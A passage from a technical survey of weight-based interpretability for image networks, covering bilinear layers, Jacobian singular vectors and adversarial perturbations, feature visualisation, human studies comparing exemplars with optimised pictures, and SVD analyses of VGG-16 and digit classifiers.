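Boix-Adsera and colleagues then built a dataset on which the ansatz fails almost completely. Each example has four numbers, and the network must learn $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. Nearly every example is (1, 1, 0, 0), so small changes to the first two inputs affect the output most on average. But the network must also fit the rare other examples, and the coefficient of $x_3x_4$ is 50 times that of $x_1x_2$, so most of the weight goes to the last two inputs. The layer's top singular vectors therefore describe inputs that are zero in almost all the data. The similarity between $W^TW$ and $G$ was below 0.068, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

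### Bilinear layers

ReLU makes it hard to work out from the weights alone how a direction affects the output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a kind of layer that avoids this problem. A bilinear layer applies two linear maps to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Zx)$$

If $w_a$ and $z_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $Z$ that belong to neuron $a$, written as columns, the neuron's output is

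$$(w_a \cdot x)(z_a \cdot x) = x^T w_a z_a^T x$$

The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the neurons, with weights $p_{ca}$, so

$$y_c = x^T Q_c\, x \qquad \text{with} \qquad Q_c = \sum_a p_{ca}\, w_a z_a^T$$

This is a quadratic form. It multiplies every pair of input values together, weights each product by an entry of $Q_c$ and adds the results. The entries in positions $(i, j)$ and $(j, i)$ both multiply $x_ix_j$, so only their sum matters. Replacing $Q_c$ by $(Q_c + Q_c^T)/2$ therefore leaves every score unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric. Pearce and colleagues call this the interaction matrix. Because it is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the score becomes

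$$y_c = \lambda_1 (v_1 \cdot x)^2 + \lambda_2 (v_2 \cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

For a symmetric matrix, the eigendecomposition is the same as the SVD apart from signs, since the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. A pattern counts as evidence for the class if its eigenvalue is positive and against it if its eigenvalue is negative.

Consider a single neuron that multiplies the left pixel by the right one. Its matrix and the symmetric version are

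$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are brightness, with eigenvalue 1/2, and contrast, with eigenvalue −1/2. For the picture (2, 0), both dot products are √2, so the score is ½(√2)² − ½(√2)² = 1 − 1 = 0, which matches 2 × 0. Because the dot products are squared, a pattern and its photographic negative produce the same response, so the arbitrary sign of a singular vector doesn't matter.

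Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In each network, a linear map turns the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, a bilinear layer follows, and a final linear map gives ten scores. They used the first map to convert each eigenvector back to pixels. The top positive pattern for a digit either was a curve segment specific to that digit or resembled a typical example of it. For the digit 5, the first two patterns respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. Negative patterns were less intuitive, but one for the digit 4 matches a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9.

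On Fashion-MNIST, the top patterns detected edges at particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Each has a positive region next to a negative one, so light on only one side gives a strong response, while equal light on both sides cancels out.

Each digit has up to 512 of these patterns, but keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top patterns were also stable across training runs of the same network size, where the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) of 0.8 to 0.9. This makes it less likely that the leading patterns are accidents of near-tied eigenvalues.

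The pictures also revealed overfitting. Without countermeasures, the patterns put weight on isolated pixels near the border, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training pictures removed these specks and made the patterns look more like digits. Test accuracy at five noise levels, from none to the strongest, was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. Moderate noise improved both accuracy and appearance, but the strongest noise gave the most digit-like patterns and the lowest accuracy.

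To check that the border pixels mattered, Pearce and colleagues used the patterns to design masks that change only pixels active in fewer than 1% of the images. The network misclassified pictures more often when these masks were added than when scrambled versions were. They also built a mask from a pattern for the digit 3 and adjusted it so that it would not activate other patterns. The adjusted mask worked, although it no longer looked like a 3.

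The most convincing test used a network whose learned feature was known in advance. It was trained to output "true" when a picture resembled one particular image of a 1, or the negative of that image. The interaction matrix for "true" minus "false" had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, and the next largest in magnitude was 0.04. The top eigenvector matched the chosen image and was enough to perform the task. Someone could have worked out what the network had learned by examining its weights, without seeing any of the data.

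The method requires output directions whose meaning is already known. In a shallow network the class scores provide them, but in deeper networks Pearce and colleagues had to obtain them from data. Flattening all the interaction matrices into rows and taking an ordinary SVD removes this requirement. On MNIST, the top output direction found this way separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from the digit 5, which has a horizontal line. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector may still combine several meanings, especially when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular. They suggest using learned weight components to avoid this.

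### Deep layers and the Jacobian

Most image classifiers use ReLU or something similar, so their deeper layers have no exact matrix that acts on pixels. They do have an approximate one near any given picture. If $f(x)$ is the output of some layer for picture $x$, then for a small change $\varepsilon$

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\varepsilon$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a matrix with a row for each number in the layer's output and a column for each pixel value. In a ReLU network, it is the product of the layer matrices up to that point, with the rows for neurons that ReLU has switched off set to zero. Its right singular vectors have one entry per pixel value, so they can be displayed as images at any layer depth.

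Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used these directions to fool classifiers. To find a single faint pattern that changes the predicted label of most pictures it is added to, they stacked the Jacobians of 64 pictures and looked for the top singular vector of the stack. For one layer of VGG-19, the stacked matrix would occupy about 30 terabytes.

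Power iteration finds the top singular vector by starting from any picture, multiplying it by $J$ and then by $J^T$, rescaling the result and repeating. Each round multiplies the part of the picture along $v_i$ by $s_i^2$, so the strongest direction soon dominates. For the two-pixel layer from the first section, starting from (1, 0) and leaving out the rescaling, one round gives (25, 20) and the next gives (1025, 1000), already close to the brightness direction (1, 1). Deep-learning software can compute both products without storing $J$, using the same machinery it uses for training.

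For an ordinary singular vector, this procedure would be closely related to the neural feature ansatz. Multiplying the stacked Jacobians by their transpose sums the matrices $J^TJ$, which for a single output gives $G$ times the number of pictures. But Khrulkov and Oseledets limited the largest change to any pixel value instead of the pattern's overall length. Each round of their algorithm therefore keeps only the signs of the pixel values, so every value in the finished pattern is at full strength, positive or negative, which must affect how the pattern looks.

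The results were edge-like patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets found several surprisingly similar to feature visualisations (images optimised to activate a chosen neuron) from an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet, another classifier. They suggest that the patterns fool a network by disrupting its detection of edges. This is plausible, but some of the resemblance may come from the convolutional architecture, because repeated edges produce a response at every position, like the stripes in the four-pixel example. Comparing trained and untrained networks would help separate the two explanations.

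The patterns were tested on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best pattern from each network changed the predicted label of 52% of pictures for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50. A larger singular value did not reliably mean a stronger effect. Of four VGG-19 layers listed, the one with the smallest singular value (785) gave the best pattern, while a layer with a value of 3,064 reached 52%. VGG-19's best pattern also changed 60% of VGG-16's labels, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. The three networks are evidently sensitive to some of the same patterns. However, a picture's new label can't be predicted from the name "edges". With a pattern added, a photograph of mashed potato was labelled a head of cabbage by VGG-16 and a flatworm by VGG-19.

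A weight matrix applies to every input, whereas a Jacobian is accurate only near the picture it was computed for. The difference is easy to see in the two-pixel layer followed by ReLU:

| Picture | Neurons switched on | Jacobian's top input direction | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both | (1, 1)/√2, brightness | 6.7 |
| (1, −1) | first | (1, 0), left pixel | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | second | (4, 5)/√41, uneven brightness | 6.4 |

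The weights are the same in all three rows. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) describes an earlier finding from networks that remove noise from images. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying a picture by the network's Jacobian at that picture reproduces the output exactly. For (1, −1), this gives (3, 0). A different picture usually needs a new Jacobian, unless it leaves the same neurons switched on.

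Stacking the Jacobians from many pictures gives singular vectors that are a compromise between those pictures. In Khrulkov and Oseledets' experiments it was a fairly stable one, since 16 pictures were enough to produce a pattern with a fooling rate of 56%. The Jacobian of a deep layer combines that layer's weights with those of every layer before it, so its singular vectors don't show what the layer itself contributes.

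## Making pictures of directions inside the network

Beyond the first layer, an input direction is a list of channel weights, so people can't view it directly as a picture. Instead, researchers look for pictures that produce a strong signal along the direction. They can compute such a picture from scratch, which is called feature visualisation, or search a dataset for existing ones, which are called exemplar images. Researchers used both techniques on neurons and channels before applying them to singular vectors, and most of the evidence about how well the techniques work still concerns neurons.

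### Computing a picture from noise

Feature visualisation tries to make a picture for which an objective, a number the network computes from the picture, is as large as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists several objectives, including the output of a channel at one position, its output over all positions, and a class score. The process starts with a picture of random noise. Software computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the objective. Repeating this step is called gradient ascent. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for each picture.

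On its own, this procedure produces a picture of fine, meaningless speckle that still gives a strong response. The speckle seems closely related to adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool a classifier. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand its origin, but they suspect pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions, because both put chequerboard patterns into the gradient. Their remedies guide the search towards pictures that look more like photographs.

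One remedy is to transform the picture at random before every step. The software shifts it by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A larger shape keeps its effect after a small shift, but speckle that depends on the exact position of each pixel does not.

In another remedy, the software adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to the picture instead of its pixel values. It scales these strengths so that all wavelengths have equal energy. Photographs contain much more energy in long waves than in short ones, so with this scaling a step changes broad shapes more than fine grain. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the software works with mixtures of the three that vary independently. These changes don't affect which picture has the highest objective,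 but gradient ascent can end at a different picture. Olah and colleagues thought the results looked much better, although they couldn't tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also affects where it ends.

A single optimised picture may show only one of the patterns that activate a neuron. To find others, Olah and colleagues optimise several pictures together and reward them for being different. For each picture they compute a table $G$ with one entry for every pair of channels,

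$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y)$$

where $A_i(x,y)$ is the output of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. The table records which channels respond in the same places, but not where those places are, so it describes texture more than layout. The diversity term is

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the tables of pictures $a$ and $b$, added up over all pairs, with a minus sign. In one case, the ordinary optimised picture had eyes and downward curves, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects fur. The dataset supported this reading, since the neuron also responded to a spoon with a similar colour and texture. But the diversity term can also add irrelevant details, including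 eyes, simply because they make the pictures different.

Every constraint of this kind involves a trade-off. Without constraints, the result is speckle. Combining the objective with a model trained on photographs produces the most realistic pictures, but then it is hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the added model.

### The objective for a singular vector

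Praggastis and colleagues use the same procedure with a different objective. Let $T$ be the picture and $T_L$ the input that layer $L$ receives when the network processes $T$. For singular component $i$, they look for the picture that maximises

$$\sum_j s_i v_i^T\,\Psi(T_L)_j = \sum_j u_i^T\,\overline{W}\,\Psi(T_L)_j$$

where $\Psi(T_L)_j$ is the receptive field at position $j$. The two sides are equal because $u_i^T\overline{W} = s_i v_i^T$. One picture therefore serves for both directions of the component. It produces a strong signal along the input direction, which means that the layer's output before the bias and ReLU also has a large component along the output direction. Since $s_i$ multiplies the whole sum, it has no effect on which picture is best.

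Researchers also make pictures for groups of singular vectors by adding the objectives together with weights $w_i$. Because the objectives are linear in the vectors, the sum is the objective for one combined direction, $w_1s_1v_1 + w_2s_2v_2 + \dots$. This direction depends on the signs of the vectors, which are arbitrary. In the two-pixel layer from the first section, adding the brightness and contrast components with equal weights gives (6.3, 3.2), which gives more weight to the left pixel. If the software had returned the contrast component with the opposite sign, the sum would be (3.2, 6.3), with more weight on the right pixel. A picture for a group is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher has fixed the signs first.

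Praggastis and colleagues warn that adding the signals over all positions can smear them across the picture and lose the density they have in real images. For instance, without wrap-around, the edge filter from the four-pixel example has three responses, $x_2 - x_1$, $x_3 - x_2$ and $x_4 - x_3$, which add up to $x_4 - x_1$. The picture that maximizes this sum has the darkest possible first pixel and the brightest possible last pixel, but the two pixels between them can have any values, so a gradual ramp scores as well as a sharp edge.

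The same thing happens in deeper layers. As the filter slides across the layer's input, nearly every input value meets every weight in its channel, so

$$\sum_j v_i^T\,\Psi(T_L)_j \approx \sum_c \Big(\sum_{a,b} v_{i,c,a,b}\Big)\Big(\sum_{x,y} T_{L,c}(x,y)\Big)$$

where $c$ is the channel, $(a,b)$ a position within the filter and $(x,y)$ a position in the layer's input. The right-hand side contains only the total weight and the total activation of each channel. Apart from effects at the border, the optimised picture does not depend on how the weights are arranged within the 3 by 3 patch. In the first layer of the digit classifier, which has one input channel, the objective would simply favour a picture that is as bright or as dark as possible.

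This may partly explain why Praggastis and colleagues found feature visualisation more informative in the later layers of larger networks. The channels there respond to more complicated patterns, so even their totals are useful. The researchers' own explanation is that receptive fields in later layers cover larger regions of the picture. A researcher could keep the arrangement of the weights by maximising the signal at a single position, as in one of the objectives that Olah and colleagues list for neurons. Applying ReLU to the signal at each position before adding would also help, because it would stop negative signals from cancelling positive ones.

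Both ends of a singular vector can carry a signal through ReLU, so the negative end needs its own picture. The same procedure produces it by negating the objective. By contrast, a channel measured after ReLU cannot output less than zero, so pictures at its low end only show what the channel ignores. Praggastis and colleagues concentrated on positive signals but suggest that negative ones deserve further study.

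### Exemplars, heat maps and similarity overlays

Because optimised pictures have these limitations, Praggastis and colleagues supplement them with exemplar images, which they choose from the training or test set using the same objective. Exemplars are real photographs, so they cannot contain speckle. But objects in photographs occur together. If a direction responds to dogs' eyes, its exemplars will also show dogs' faces, and a person can't tell from them which of the two matters.

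Ranking photographs by a summed signal also favours weak signals spread over the whole picture. With 676 positions, a signal of 0.1 everywhere adds up to 67.6, more than a single signal of 50 on an otherwise neutral picture. Ranking by the strongest signal at any position would reverse the order. The two rankings can therefore give different exemplars, and so different names, for the same direction.

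A heat map shows where in a photograph the signal occurs. Praggastis and colleagues multiply the direction's response map by its singular value and show positive values in red and negative values in blue. The map is exact because it requires no optimisation or assumptions about what pictures should look like. It also keeps the information about density that the sum discards. Heat maps are most useful in early layers, where the activations keep much of the photograph's spatial layout.

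Praggastis and colleagues connect optimised pictures to photographs with similarity overlays, a technique from Fong and colleagues. At each position, a layer's output is a vector with one number per channel. The overlay highlights positions where these vectors have a high cosine similarity in two pictures. They used overlays on the 11th convolutional layer of VGG-16 to compare one singular vector's optimised picture with two photographs of dogs. The comparison uses the whole output vector, so two regions can match for reasons unrelated to the singular vector. The pictures also need a fairly high resolution.

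### Tests with people

Olah and colleagues argue that optimised pictures separate the causes of a response from things that merely occur alongside them. If so, people who have seen optimised pictures should predict a neuron's response better than people who have seen exemplars. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

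Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% with exemplars, and they were 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars. With no reference pictures, they were close to chance. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, with no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Channels chosen because they looked easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, so the result doesn't seem to come from an unlucky choice of channels.

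The second experiment also varied the number of pictures. With only one strongly activating picture, accuracy was about 64% for optimised pictures and 73% for exemplars. With nine of the most activating pictures and nine of the least activating, it was 72% and 91%. Adding the least activating pictures tended to improve accuracy, and three participants said these pictures were important to their decisions.

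Exemplars might have an unfair advantage in this task, because the test pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how a network behaves on natural pictures. But people could also succeed by matching whole scenes, without knowing which part of a scene matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore used an intervention. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 channel and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square to keep the activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

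People who saw no reference pictures were right 60% of the time, and people who saw optimised pictures were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw exemplars, a mixture of both kinds, or exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch scored 66% to 67%. Each condition had 50 participants. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible would have scored 63%. Optimised pictures helped a little, but this study gives no evidence that they reveal causes better than exemplars do.

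The results so far come from one old network, GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph choice task with nine networks, including vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units (channels or similar single outputs). For every network, exemplars gave an accuracy of around 80% and helped more than optimised pictures. None of the newer networks had units easier to understand than GoogLeNet's.

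These scores came from an easy version of the task, in which one photograph was among the most strongly activating in the dataset and the other among the least. For two networks, the researchers also used less extreme photographs. Even at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy with exemplars dropped sharply, and accuracy with optimised pictures fell almost to chance. The activations had a single smooth peak, so there was no sign that the units switched to a different behaviour at the extremes. People had learned to recognise the most extreme pictures without understanding the units' ordinary responses. A name for a singular vector could have the same problem if it is based only on the pictures at the two ends.

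### Success by elimination

Even the 80% may overstate what people understood. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants often solved the task by ruling out the photograph that resembled the least activating pictures. To test this, they repeated the experiment on two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking. Those pictures contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

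This bonus differs between networks, so it can reverse their ranking. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. Elimination may also explain some of the improvement that Borowski and colleagues saw when they added the least activating pictures.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. They applied them to directions from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. These autoencoders used 38 directions per vector, out of 7,680 (3,840 for the smallest network). For each direction, participants saw an optimised picture and nine exemplars, each with a heat map. In one task they clicked where they expected the direction to respond in a new photograph. In the other they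 described the direction in their own words.

To score a click, Colin and colleagues compare it with a heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels whose heat-map values are no higher than the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for the map's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

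so a click on an average spot always scores 0.5. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel that beats 80% of the others. If the response is spread out and the average is at the 50th percentile, the score is 0.8. If the response is concentrated in a small region and the average is at the 90th percentile, the score is only 0.44, because the person has missed the region.

The study covered six vision transformers and 377 participants. The table shows the click scores multiplied by 100, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction, and people's confidence in their descriptions on a scale of 1 to 5. The first two networks learned from labelled pictures, and the other four are newer general-purpose networks.

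| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score and the least agreement. The differences in confidence are small, but they are a good reason not to treat a feeling of recognition as evidence. Networks whose directions responded in small, well-defined regions had higher click scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across only six networks. But Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no reliable relationship between how localised an individual unit's response was and how well people understood the unit.

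### Unreliable pictures and newer methods

The tests above measure how much people learn from the pictures. A separate concern is whether the pictures represent the network correctly in the first place. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel cite a demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues that feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead. A unit with two pixels is enough to show how this could happen. Let pixel values run from −1 to 1, and suppose that the two pixels never differ by more than 1 in a real photograph. The unit computes

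$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 10\max(x_1 - x_2 - 1,\ 0)$$

On every photograph the last term is zero, so the unit measures overall brightness. But its largest output is 10, for the picture (1, −1), while the all-white picture (1, 1) gives 2. An optimised picture that reaches the maximum would therefore show contrast, which doesn't affect the unit's output on photographs. Exemplars avoid this error because they are photographs. A constraint that keeps neighbouring pixels similar would also avoid it, but only because someone already knew that neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar and built that into the method.

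Pictures of singular vectors can have the same problem. The vector is computed exactly from the layer's weights, but the picture optimised for it also depends on all the earlier layers, which could respond to unnatural pictures in ways they never respond to photographs.

Newer methods try to produce better pictures. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares EnergyDPS with two other methods, MACO and DiffExplainer, on 100 random directions from sparse autoencoders. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear that theme was from 1 to 4. Both the people and the AI models rated EnergyDPS highest. This small pilot study didn't test whether the theme predicts what the direction responds to, so a method could score well by producing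 pictures with a clear but wrong theme.

Testing every direction in a network with people would be expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that their experiment would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone. They released their responses as a dataset to help others develop automatic scores. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed such a score in 2024 by replacing the human judge with a measure of how similar two pictures look, and its results correlated with the human ones. The differences between networks came mostly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret, which they linked to superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

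*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automatic scores for how clear a set of exemplars is and whether it mixes several concepts. In user studies, the scores often did better than the participants. The scores need only exemplars, so a researcher could compute them for every singular vector in a layer, and for random directions as a comparison. But a high clarity score would show only that the top pictures resemble one another. The tests with less extreme photographs showed that people can recognise the top pictures and still fail to predict the rest.

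### From neurons to singular vectors

None of these experiments tested singular vectors. Borowski and colleagues and both human studies led by Zimmermann used channels or similar single units, and the two 2026 studies used directions from sparse autoencoders. The findings about the pictures probably apply to singular vectors too, because only the objective differs in the procedure for making them. There is no obvious reason why optimised pictures should work better than exemplars for singular vectors when they don't for neurons, or why extreme pictures should be a better guide to ordinary responses.

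A score of 80% for neurons is no reason to expect the same accuracy for other directions, including singular vectors. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel state that their approach assumes features correspond to single units, but a singular vector usually combines many channels. *Network Dissection* (2017) also found that random rotations of a layer's channels reduced the number of recognisable concepts.

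The experiments would also need changes to work with singular vectors. Colin and colleagues excluded directions that were active on more than 10% of image patches, but a singular vector gives a positive or negative signal on almost every patch, so researchers would first have to decide how strong a signal counts as active. The task of choosing between two photographs would be especially misleading, because the "least activating" pictures for a singular vector are the exemplars of its negative end. A participant who recognised only that end could still get every answer right. Each end would need its own test, with neutral pictures as the alternative.

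## What the singular vectors of convolutional classifiers show

The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have more than 4,000 singular components, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to look at. Praggastis and colleagues sorted directions by the classes of image they respond to. Meller and Berkouk linked the directions of each layer to those of the next and looked for strong chains. Both groups decomposed the unfolding, which has one row for each filter. Members of both groups also gave differing descriptions of the top direction in VGG-16's middle layers.

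### Sorting directions by class

Praggastis and colleagues define the signal of a direction as the dot product of a receptive field with $v_i$, multiplied by $s_i$. They call a direction significant for a picture if its signal, averaged over all positions, exceeds a threshold $q$. Each layer has one threshold, a high quantile (such as 85%) of the signals from a sample of pictures. A direction is significant for a class if it is significant for at least $p$% of the class's pictures. They require $p$ to be above 50 and use 75 in most of their examples.

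The result is a hypergraph. An edge in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, while an edge in a hypergraph can contain any number of them. Here the nodes are singular vectors, and each class is an edge containing all the vectors that are significant for it. Suppose that a layer has five directions and that these percentages of pictures exceed the threshold:

| Direction | Cats | Dogs | Trucks | Significant for (p = 75) |
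|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 92% | 88% | all three |
| B | 90% | 84% | 12% | cats, dogs |
| C | 81% | 77% | 30% | cats, dogs |
| D | 8% | 5% | 79% | trucks |
| E | 80% | 60% | 20% | cats |

B and C form a group because they are significant for exactly the same classes. One group ranks above another if its classes include all of the other's and at least one more, so A ranks above B and C, which rank above E. D ranks below A but neither above nor below B, C or E. Praggastis and colleagues call this ordering a semantic hierarchy, and describe the features at the top as more general and those at the bottom as more specific.

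"General" here means only that many classes produce a strong signal. The label doesn't describe the pattern itself, and it depends on the settings. If $p$ were 55 instead of 75, E would also be significant for dogs and would count as general, like B and C.

The hypergraph also depends on the arbitrary signs of the singular vectors. Only positive averages can exceed the threshold, so a direction with an average signal of −5 for every picture is not significant for any class, but would be significant for every class if its sign were flipped.

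### Background, edges and curves in digits

Praggastis and colleagues used 50 test pictures of each digit for their digit classifier. In the second convolutional layer, with the 85% quantile, ten directions were significant for at least one digit, and these fell into four groups. The top group, which includes the direction with the largest singular value, was significant for all ten digits.

That result is less informative than it sounds. The second layer's input has passed through ReLU, so every picture's average input patch has only non-negative entries. The average patches for different digits therefore point in broadly similar directions. Any direction that lines up with what these patches share, even a random one, will get a positive average signal from nearly every picture.

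Lower in the hierarchy, Praggastis and colleagues used heat maps to describe three directions:

| Direction (counting from 0) | Where the signal is positive | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | large black regions, most strongly just to the left of white strokes | 1.41 |
| 14 | large black regions | 0.90 |
| 15 | patches with more white and narrow bands of black at the edges | 0.88 |

They conclude that this part of the hierarchy seems to separate digits partly by how much of the picture is background. The heat maps support this, but the response to black regions may simply come from the first layer's biases. If black pixels enter the network as zeros, the first layer outputs only its biases there, so the second layer receives the same vector at every background position. A direction aligned with this vector will respond wherever there is enough background.

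The singular values of directions 14 and 15 differ by only 0.02, so the near-tie problem from the first section may apply. A little more training could mix the "black region" direction with the "white with narrow black bands" direction.

Praggastis and colleagues also describe the direction with singular value 1.41 as slightly enhanced and the other two as slightly suppressed, based on whether each value is above or below 1. That comparison has little meaning in a ReLU network, where only the ratios between singular values within a layer are informative. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 would make all three directions look enhanced without changing any class score.

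In the first fully connected layer, with the 95% quantile, the optimised pictures for the two largest singular values showed an S-curve and a figure eight. Praggastis and colleagues found the shapes in this layer easier to make out than those in the second convolutional layer and attribute this to depth. The optimisation objective may also contribute. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position, so its objective keeps the spatial arrangement that a convolutional layer's summed objective discards.

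An S-curve and a figure eight are plausible building blocks for digits, but people would also readily see these shapes in many blurred mixtures of digits. Praggastis and colleagues did not test whether the two directions respond to new digits as these names imply.

### Animals, vehicles and dogs in VGG-16

Praggastis and colleagues then applied the method to VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They showed part of the hierarchy for the seventh convolutional layer, using the 90% quantile and a majority of just over 50%. The optimised pictures had softer edges for directions connected with animals than for those connected with vehicles.

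This comparison is better evidence than a single example because labelled photographs determine which classes a direction belongs to, while gradient ascent produces the picture without using those labels. But the researchers knew the classes when they looked at each optimised picture, which makes it easy to see softness where they expect fur. They could check this by showing strangers the pictures without labels and asking them to choose "animal" or "vehicle", where guessing gives 50%. Even if the strangers scored well, the directions might respond to colour or background rather than edges, since vehicles differ from animals in all three.

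For VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which has larger pictures, the optimised pictures had better resolution and tended to be easier to interpret. The published example is the direction from the eleventh convolutional layer that Praggastis and colleagues compared with two photographs of dogs using similarity overlays. The direction was significant for both photographs.

The two dogs' shared direction is very weak evidence, because the threshold for this example was the 50% quantile, which half of all sampled signals exceed. Even if the signals of two photographs were unrelated, about a quarter of the layer's 512 directions, or 128, would be significant for both.

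Praggastis and colleagues put optimised pictures and exemplars for every layer of this network online, so readers can see more than the printed example. Davis Brown, one of the group, later commented on a post that applied the SVD to language models. He wrote that the group had found singular directions "at times more interpretable" than neurons. He called this a qualitative finding and gave no count, so it could describe most directions or a handful.

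Praggastis and colleagues did not compare the singular vectors with random directions. To do so, a researcher could draw a random set of perpendicular directions in the same layer, make optimised pictures and choose exemplars in the same way, and mix these with the pictures for the singular vectors. People who didn't know which were which would then name the patterns and predict responses to new photographs. If the random directions did as well, the recognisable patterns would come from the network's activations in general rather than from the SVD. Newer studies have applied the SVD to other architectures. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* decomposes the fully connected parts of transformers, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* deals with language models. Their results can't confirm or refute what Praggastis and colleagues saw in VGG-16.

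### Linking one layer to the next

Meller and Berkouk did include a random baseline, although they used it for the connections between directions rather than for pictures. They call each singular component a "spectral neuron". If $u_m$ is an output direction of one fully connected layer and $v'_n$ is an input direction of the next, the strength of the link between them is

$$a_{mn} = (v'_n \cdot u_m)^2$$

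A value of 1 means that the first component writes exactly the pattern the second reads, and 0 means that the two patterns are perpendicular. Squaring removes the arbitrary signs. The formula leaves out the singular values and the ReLU between the layers, so it measures only how the weights line up and doesn't describe how the network processes a particular image.

Even unrelated directions are rarely perpendicular, so Meller and Berkouk worked out how strong a link arises by chance. Rotating two random directions of length one in $n$ dimensions together doesn't change their dot product, so we can rotate them until the second is (1, 0, 0, …). The squared dot product is then the square of the first direction's first entry. The squares of that direction's $n$ entries add up to 1, and they all have the same average because the direction is random, so the squared dot product is $1/n$ on average.

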